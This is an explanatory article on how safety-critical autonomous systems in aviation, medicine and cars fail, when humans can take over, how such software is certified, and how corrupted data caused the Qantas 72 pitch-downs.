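# How life-critical autonomous systems fail, and when a human can take over

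## Faults, fallbacks and the role of the human backup

Software flies airliners, doses patients, drives cars and aims weapons. A failure can kill someone, so engineers assume that something in the system will eventually go wrong and provide a fallback, which takes over when the main part fails. The fallback may be a second computer, a simpler mode of operation or a person. Switching to it is called failover.

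A supervised autonomous system needs a human to watch continuously and step in when necessary, as the driver must with most driver-assistance features. An unsupervised system, such as a pacemaker or a driverless taxi, runs with nobody watching and either handles a fault itself or requests help. Both kinds eventually encounter an unhandled case, a situation for which the design has no correct response.

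### What goes wrong

Hardware can fail when a chip overheats, a sensor ices over, or a particle from space flips a bit in memory. Engineers have long dealt with this kind of fault, and when one part fails, an identical spare usually still works.

Software doesn't wear out, but it can do exactly what its programmers wrote and still fail in a situation nobody foresaw. When F-22 fighters first deployed overseas in 2007, crossing the International Date Line crashed their computers, and the aircraft lost navigation and communication. The case comes from Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023.

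Software can also fail because its requirements were wrong, even if the programmers implemented them faithfully. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) distinguishes "correct" software, which meets its written requirements, from "perfect" software, which meets the requirements it should have had. For example, a fuel system's software is correct but not perfect if it pumps fuel between tanks exactly as specified and still unbalances the aircraft or starves an engine.

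An unforeseen situation is hard to distinguish from a wrong requirement, since one can always say that the requirement should have mentioned the situation. Prokop doubts that this helps much, because it seems unlikely that anyone would have written down that calculations must account for crossing the date line. A realistic test flight seems more likely to expose the omission.

Ordinary programming mistakes seem to cause only a minority of software failures. Rushby holds that essentially all failures of flight software trace to bad requirements and none to coding errors, though the evidence is incident reports and anecdote, because companies keep their internal data private. In Prokop's data, 18% of incidents were ordinary programming mistakes and 40% came from missing code. More than half of those incidents involved spacecraft, which may explain some of the difference from Rushby's account.

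### Detecting a fault and surviving it

A fault has to be detected before anything can take over. On the Airbus A320, each flight control computer has one channel that calculates a command and another that checks it. If the two disagree by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes this arrangement and a cheaper device, the watchdog timer. The software must signal the timer once in every interval. If the software gets stuck in an endless loop, the signal stops and the watchdog can restart the processor.

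A watchdog can detect a computer that has stopped responding, but not one that keeps producing wrong answers on schedule, and wrong answers made up 85% of Prokop's incidents. Prokop judged that a reboot would have cleared only 4 of the 55. These numbers probably overstate the problem for software in general, because a fault that a watchdog fixed in half a second would rarely be recorded as an incident. Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. Prokop files the 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket under wrong output, whereas Ashmore and colleagues describe its two navigation units shutting themselves down.

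The classic remedy for broken parts is redundancy, in which several units do the same job. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains a common version in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer, so a bit flipped in one channel is outvoted. If each channel fails with probability *p* during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million when *p* is one in a thousand. The voter can fail too, so a 1962 analysis by Lyons triples it as well. Redundancy can also protect the values in a computer's memory. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value and repaired a corrupted copy from the others.

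That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Three identical programs that receive the same input will make the same mistake, and the voter will pass it on because all three agree. This is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. On Ariane 5, the active navigation unit shut down when a number grew too large for its storage space. The backup, running identical software, had just shut down for the same reason.

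In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the computers' software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without showing the problem.

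One defence is dissimilar design, which means building the redundant copies differently so that they don't all fail in the same way. The A320 has two types of flight control computer, which use different processors and run four separate pieces of software between them. At least once, an air-conditioning failure combined with a batch of components that couldn't tolerate the heat disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over the controls.

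But different versions of a program aren't necessarily independent. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than chance would predict. When Boeing was developing the forerunner of the 777's flight controls, its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer effectively separate. And if a requirement is wrong, every version written to it will contain the error.

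Designers can also plan for a system to lose some functions and keep the rest. Such degraded modes are routine on spacecraft. When a spacecraft detects a problem, it can switch to a "safe mode" that maintains power and communication while engineers on the ground work out what happened.

### Whether the machine can stop

How good a fallback has to be depends heavily on whether the machine has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop working without causing harm.

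A radiotherapy machine can reach a safe state immediately by switching off the beam. The patient misses part of a treatment, which staff can finish another day. A car takes several seconds to reach a safe state. From a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and something must still steer the car during that time. A live traffic lane is also a poor place to stop, so designers of automated cars aim for a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, preferably out of the way.

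An aircraft in flight has no safe state. It must keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take hours over an ocean. So its essential controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they can keep working after a fault.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes a related distinction for industrial plant between passive protective actions, such as removing power, and those that need continued effort, such as emergency cooling. The second kind depends on electricity, water or air supplies that the same emergency may have cut off.

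The distinction also determines whether a restart helps. Ashmore and colleagues mention a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Momentum carried the aircraft through, and the pilot didn't notice. Prokop lists the Israeli lunar lander Beresheet, whose computer rebooted during its descent in 2019. The reboots shut down the engine, and the lander was lost.

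### Four places for a human

A person can have one of four roles in relation to a life-critical autonomous system, and it helps to ask what happens in each if the person does nothing.

- The person approves each action, as when a weapon's crew must authorise every launch. If nobody responds, nothing happens, which is a good property wherever inaction is harmless. The price is a delay on every action, including all the ones the machine had right.
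- The person watches continuously and can override. If the watcher does nothing, the machine carries on, errors included. The watcher has to spot the problem as well as solve it, often with no alarm, because the software has not detected anything wrong.
- The person is on call. The machine detects its own trouble and requests a takeover, a human's resumption of control, or remote assistance, which is advice from someone elsewhere. This covers only the faults that the machine can detect, and it has to stay safe by itself until an answer comes.
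- The person is absent. Nobody is going to take over a pacemaker between one heartbeat and the next, so the whole fallback has to be inside the design.

Real systems mix these. An airline pilot watches the autopilot during cruise and is in effect on call to take over when it disconnects. The time available also varies. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, observe that both cars and medical devices rely on human oversight, but that medical uses of AI are typically less time-sensitive. A driver may have two seconds to respond, while a doctor can take much longer to consider a scan.

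### The arithmetic of a fallback

The basic sum is short:

accident rate = rate of unhandled faults × probability that the fallback fails when called on

The fault rate is measured per hour of operation, while the fallback's failure rate is measured per demand, meaning each time the fallback is needed. Multiplying the two gives accidents per hour.

Suppose the automation meets a fault it can't handle once in 10,000 hours, and the target is no more than one catastrophe per billion hours, the order of magnitude that aviation regulators use for the worst failures. The fallback can then fail at most once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the fallback is a person who fails once in 100 times, there would be one catastrophe per million hours, a thousand times the target rate. The system would meet the target with that person only if the automation needed help no more than once in 10 million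 hours.

A failure rate of 1 in 100 is about the best that HSE will credit to a person. In its guidance for plants with major accident hazards, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on 1 call in 10. It allows 1 in 100 only after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring of all three. EEMUA, an industry body for plant operators, uses the same 1 in 10 threshold in its definition *Safety Related Alarm*. Anyone who claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the human response to it must design the whole arrangement as a safety system. With the typical figure of 1 in 10, the example above misses its target by a factor of ten thousand.

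These are planning conventions for control rooms, not measurements of pilots or drivers. The nearest thing to such measurements is a set of experiments in which researchers confronted people with an unexpected emergency.

### People under surprise

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues put 45 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator and briefed them on how to recover from a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. During what the pilots thought was a familiarisation flight, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half completed the most important step, keeping the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

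That experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, in varying order. Sixteen began with the correct nose-down input when warned, compared with 6 when not warned. Without warning, the average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of the increase arose because the experimenters had just drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments.

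Yet all 20 recovered both times. Whether the human fallback failed 14 times in 20 or never depends on how much room for error the situation allows. An untidy recovery is fine at 20,000 feet but may not be near the ground. Time matters too, because a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to research cited by Flight Safety Foundation.

Drivers did worse at avoiding a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and they had been explicitly told about the system's limits, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with the object.

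This evidence doesn't establish a precise failure rate for humans in rare emergencies, and small experiments can't. Twenty successes in twenty tries are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%. Showing that people fail less than once in 100,000 calls to take over would require about 300,000 surprise trials without a failure. The evidence fits HSE's range of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 much better than it fits 1 in 100,000, and people on the test track failed more often than 1 in 10. Real emergencies are also rarer than simulated ones. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet the once-in-10,000-hours fault about every twelve years, and their skills may have faded in the meantime.

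### When multiplying is wrong

The sum above is correct only if the fallback is in its ordinary condition when it is needed. The formula should use the probability that the fallback fails *given that this fault has just happened*, which can be far higher than its average failure rate. A power cut may stop the computer and also darken the displays that the human needs. A fault can also mislead the human. If a bad sensor feeds both the automation and the pilot's instrument, a pilot who responds correctly to that instrument can make things worse.

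Even a small share of faults that also disable the fallback can dominate the accident rate. Suppose a fraction *b* of faults disable the fallback, and it fails with probability *q* on the rest. The accident rate is then the fault rate times *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*. In the earlier example, suppose the fallback fails once in 100,000 calls. If 1% of faults also disable it, the rate is back to one catastrophe per million hours, the same as with the fallible person. Improving the fallback's reliability on the other 99% of faults would barely change that rate, so only making it more independent of the faults helps.

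Rushby identifies one case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It involves a monitor, a very simple program that checks only whether the main system is breaking a safety rule and, if so, makes other systems ignore the main system's output. A program that simple might be perfect, meaning that it never fails however long it runs. Its chance of being imperfect, unlike its failure rate, doesn't depend on which situations cause the main system to fail, so it can be multiplied by the main system's probability of failure. However, the monitor can raise false alarms, and it can only replace a wrong output with no output. That is enough for a radiotherapy machine, which can safely stop, but an aircraft still needs something else to fly it.

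Although nobody would claim that a person might be perfect in this sense, a person can observe the world without relying on the failed computers and make judgements that aren't based on the same requirements document. The A330 pilots in Taipei could do both, and their brake pedals still worked after all three computers had failed.

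## How software is certified for aircraft, medical devices and cars

Regulators have to approve safety-critical software before anyone can know how often it will fail. In aviation, they base approval mainly on how carefully the developers worked. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, illustrates the process with a hypothetical camera system that recognises the signs beside runways and taxiways. It could read the signs aloud to the pilot, brake the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, or guide an aircraft that has no pilot.

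### Rating the hazard

Safety engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing nothing. They assign the failure to a hazard category based on its consequences. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how much work must go into the software.

| Hazard category | Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
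|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins, or burdens the crew so much that they may make mistakes | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect | Doesn't affect safety | No limit | E |

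The letters are design assurance levels. They come from DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software that American and European regulators accept.

If the sign reader only speaks to the pilot, Dmitriev and colleagues put it at level D, because the pilot can still see the signs. The braking version is level C, since the pilot can override it. The version for a pilotless aircraft is level B or A, depending on the aircraft. All three use the same camera and recognition software, but the level rises because a human can do less about a mistake. The accuracy of the rating therefore depends on the assumptions about the crew. Boeing, for example, rated a failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, no worse than hazardous.

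Rushby gives one explanation of the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To expect none of these failures in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, which makes the same figure less strict. Separately, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

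### From requirement to code

Suppose the braking version is required to apply the brakes if the camera has detected a "do not enter" sign, the pilot has not responded to the warning, and the override is off. The developers must link this requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This is called traceability. It works in both directions, so developers can find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

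They must also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests run. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

The braking rule has three conditions. Two tests are enough to produce both outcomes: one with all three conditions true, where the aircraft brakes, and one with all three false, where it doesn't. But both tests would still pass if a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". MC/DC would catch this mistake because it takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false.

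Rushby points out that MC/DC also forces developers to write detailed requirements. The tests have to come from the requirements, so vague requirements won't produce tests that reach every branch of the code.

DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the guidelines, had 66 objectives, all of which applied at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. People independent of the developers had to carry out some of them. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, changed little of the core. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking to approved engineers whom the manufacturers employ. The argument for delegating is that these engineers know the system better than an outsider would, but the arrangement looks like a conflict of interest. The FAA certifies only whole aircraft and engines, never software by itself, because many hazards arise when separate systems interact.

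### A process without a failure rate

The hazard categories in this scheme come with probabilities, but the 66 objectives all concern whether the code is correct. DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote this warning with approval in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

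So why should more evidence of correctness make software suitable for a job where failures must be rarer? Rushby's answer relies on the chance that the software is perfect in his sense:

probability of failure ≤ probability that the software is imperfect × probability that it fails if imperfect

Nuclear engineers assume that the software is imperfect and test it heavily to bound the probability that it fails, typically at one in a thousand. Aviation certification gives no credit for the chance that imperfect software won't fail, so it relies entirely on making the software likely to be perfect. The extra objectives at level A can then be understood as increasing that likelihood.

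Rushby doubts that level A certification achieves a figure as low as one in a billion. From the incidents on record, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails perhaps once in 10 million hours, or more often. If the massive testing that aircraft undergo anyway accounts for a factor of a thousand, level A might leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. He acknowledges that these are rough guesses.

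Daniels and Tudor are more satisfied with the record. They write that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed to these guidelines failed to implement its requirements correctly. This impressive record covers only the kind of error that the process is designed to find, and Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the weak link. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its software correctly followed a requirement to hold back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight.

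### Why testing can't supply the number

An alternative is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so the software must run without failure for at least 3/λ hours.

To demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, the software would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. If all of the roughly 27,000 commercial jets in service in 2021 had carried the same software and flown 3,000 hours a year, the test would have taken 37 years. Any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

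*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as engineers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted this trend to six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

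The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This would save little time for a flight control program, which handles ten or more inputs every second. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer could test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for one failure would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. But each answer also has to be checked, which can take longer than producing it.

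Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

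A development method's good track record gives only limited confidence in the next product. If all *n* earlier projects met their targets, the same style of reasoning gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so. After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target.

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole exercise, arguing that software doesn't fail at random. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. This seems right, but it means test hours are less informative, which strengthens the case against relying on them.

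Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that some engineers had used their argument to defend the existing process. These engineers reasoned that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, certifying without a demonstration must be correct. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they would rather regulators say so and decide openly whether the risk is acceptable. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted.

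### How many miles would be enough for a car

The targets for cars are much looser, because human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. Even so, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that test driving could not show in advance that a driverless car causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car matches that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

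In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, and about a million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock had also noted that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries.

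Driverless cars may have a different mix of crashes, which could make the substitution inaccurate by raising or lowering the number of deaths per crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell more than other types.

Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which an assessor states a limited prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. By the paper's formula, about 69 million miles without a death would then give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If the prior confidence is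 only 50%, the distance goes back up to about 273 million miles. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but somebody has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a stop.

Testing is much better at exposing a bad system than at showing that a good one is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system had 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so rejecting it takes far fewer than 275 million miles.

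By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million driverless miles, about the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. Compared with human benchmarks, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires no deaths and an unchanging vehicle, and uses the death rate for all American roads as its benchmark. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The record is still strong evidence about those roads, but Waymo could not have gathered it before the cars went into service.

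### Medical devices

Medical device makers grade software much as aircraft makers do, under the international standard IEC 62304. Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Developers of class C software must document and verify the detailed design of each software unit, while developers of class A software can skip both steps.

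IEC 62304 handles the missing failure rate by requiring manufacturers to assume, when they choose a safety class, that the software will fail. They can't justify a lower class by arguing that failure is unlikely, but adding protection outside the software can lower the class. For example, software that could set a fatal infusion rate is class C, but the class can drop if a separate hardware limiter makes a dangerous rate impossible.

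A companion standard, ISO 14971, covers risk management for the whole device. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and reduces the risks that are too high. It should design the hazard out if possible, add protective measures if not, and rely on warnings and training only as a last resort. If the probability can't be estimated, the manufacturer can judge the risk by severity alone, which is safer than inventing a number. The maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine seems to have invented one when it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

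In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before they go on sale. For a moderate-risk device, the manufacturer usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk devices generally need clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. Clinical trials have the same statistical limits as test driving, so they can reveal common harms but not very rare software faults.

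A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new FDA submission, which is an obstacle for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI models. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. For example, it might plan to retrain an image-reading model on pictures from a new scanner and set a minimum accuracy for the new version. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but anything outside the plan still needs review.

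### Counting on the driver

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, accounts for human intervention when rating hazards. Engineers score each hazard for the severity of the injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability, which is how likely the driver or someone else nearby is to avoid the harm. Together, the three scores give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least rigour to D for the most.

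Suppose a fault in a steering aid could pull the car towards oncoming traffic. The injuries could be fatal and the situation is common, so severity and exposure both get the highest score. The required safety level then depends only on how likely the driver is to avoid a crash.

| Controllability | Drivers expected to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C3, difficult to control | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |
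| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | ASIL C |
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C0, controllable in general | Nearly everyone | None |

A manufacturer could therefore move the same fault from D to B by limiting the strength of the pull so that almost any driver can resist it. This is reasonable when the driver already has both hands on the wheel, but harder to defend when the driver has been watching automation for half an hour. A C1 rating means that ordinary drivers are expected to fail at most 1 time in 100, which is HSE's limit for control room operators. In the test-track experiment, 28% of drivers hit an object in plain view, which would count as C3.

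The evidence for a rating can also be weak. Under ISO 26262, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope can support a C2 rating. As with the 20 pilots who all recovered from a stall, a group that small can't rule out a failure rate above 10%. Showing C1 with 95% confidence would take about 300 drivers without a failure, and according to the standard, such a test may not be feasible.

ISO 26262 covers faults, but an automated car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for example because its camera doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. ISO 21448 covers this problem. Developers following it search for situations that the design handles badly, fix or exclude them, and try to show that few unknown ones remain, but the search has no natural end point.

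UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the developer can't count on a driver stepping in. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. A safety case can fit a novel system better than a fixed checklist can, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it. Rushby mentions a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

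### Who approves a car

American carmakers don't need the government's approval before they sell a car. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, writes the safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if it suspects otherwise. In 2026 it opened an audit query into Tesla's Cybercab, which lacks traditional human controls. Tesla had certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard and had already put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some of the standards didn't apply to an automated vehicle.

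Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that the federal standards don't address automated driving systems, so a car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". NHTSA is now revising several of the standards, including those for brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors, but the revisions mostly remove obstacles to driverless cars and don't add tests of how well they drive.

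In Europe, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum, and countries that apply a rule accept each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a system asks the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car. The European Union opened type approval to fully driverless vehicles in 2022, with an initial cap of 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

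The UN forum has also drafted a general regulation on automated driving, which it scheduled for a vote in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reporting of incidents after the sale. Unlike self-certification, it would require an independent check before the first sale. The authority still can't measure a very low death rate in advance, which is one reason the draft includes incident reporting.

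### Software that learns from examples

The braking rule in the sign reader is easy to trace to a requirement because a programmer wrote it from one. The sign reader recognises signs with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted using example images. No individual weight implements the requirement to recognise a "do not enter" sign, so tracing that requirement to the weights is not useful.

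Structural coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The network may still fail on an image unlike any it was trained on.

Dmitriev and colleagues avoided some of these problems by treating the training images as part of the requirements and reviewing them accordingly. They used 500 images from a flight simulator and tested the trained system on those and on about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. They argue that this approach can satisfy the objectives for level D, where the pilot still sees every sign. Their accuracy target was 95%, an arbitrary figure chosen for the example. Evidence that a system meets such a target falls far short of demonstrating the failure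 rates required at levels A and B.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to write general guidance before approving applications. It asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, a bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data, and a check that it behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did in development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only networks trained before deployment on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. Those limits rule out the sign reader for a pilotless aircraft. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

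The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. Its initial approvals will also exclude systems that keep learning in service.

SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for learned components, which would give both regulators a common method to accept. Progress has been slow. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, published in May 2026, still reported that there was no established certification guidance and that existing efforts were fragmented and often limited to systems with little autonomy.

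## Corrupted data in Airbus flight computers on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers twice pitched the nose down without any instruction from the pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Airbus had developed the flight control software to the strictest level of the guidelines then in force. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, a flaw in the software let through false data from one faulty unit.

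### How a second spike passed the filter

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which supply its computers with airspeed, altitude, attitude and other measurements. One of these is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. To prevent a stall, the flight control computers lower the nose when this angle appears too high.

Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began mixing brief false values, or spikes, into its output, while marking the air data as valid. Its processor had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label for another. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout.

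For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so one wild value had no effect. They couldn't do this for the angle of attack because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with three protections against bad data:

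- If a unit's angle differed too much from the middle value for more than one second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, the computer used the last good angle for the next 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, the computer limited how quickly the angle it used could change.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer took the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with anything or limiting the change, so it would not filter out a second spike at that moment. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down by simulation. Times in the table are in seconds from the start of the first spike.

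| Seconds | Unit 1 | Flight control computer | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Correct, at about 2.3° | Averages units 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 | First spike begins | Holds the last good angle | 2.3° |
| Before 1.0 | First spike ends | Keeps unit 1, because the spike was so short | 2.3° |
| 1.2 | Second spike, of 50.6°, is present | Accepts the new average unchecked | 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | Second spike continues | Commands nose down | 26° |
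| 1.6 to 3.0 | Correct again | Lets the angle fall gradually and still commands nose down | Falling |

The 26° is the average of the false 50.6° and the correct 2.3°. The limit on sudden changes then made things worse by slowing the return to the correct angle. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Switching computers didn't solve the problem either. The two channels of the active computer had read unit 1 at slightly different moments, so they calculated different elevator positions. That computer handed control of the elevators to another, which processed the angle of attack in the same way. After the second pitch-down, so many faults had accumulated that the system dropped into a simpler mode with fewer automatic protections. The ATSB thought this would have prevented further pitch-downs as severe as the first.

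### What the crew could do

The first pitch-down reached 8.4° below the horizon and threw almost everyone who was unrestrained against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, accounts for 170 of the passengers: 87 were seated with belts fastened, 60 were seated without, and 23 were out of their seats. The second pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet.

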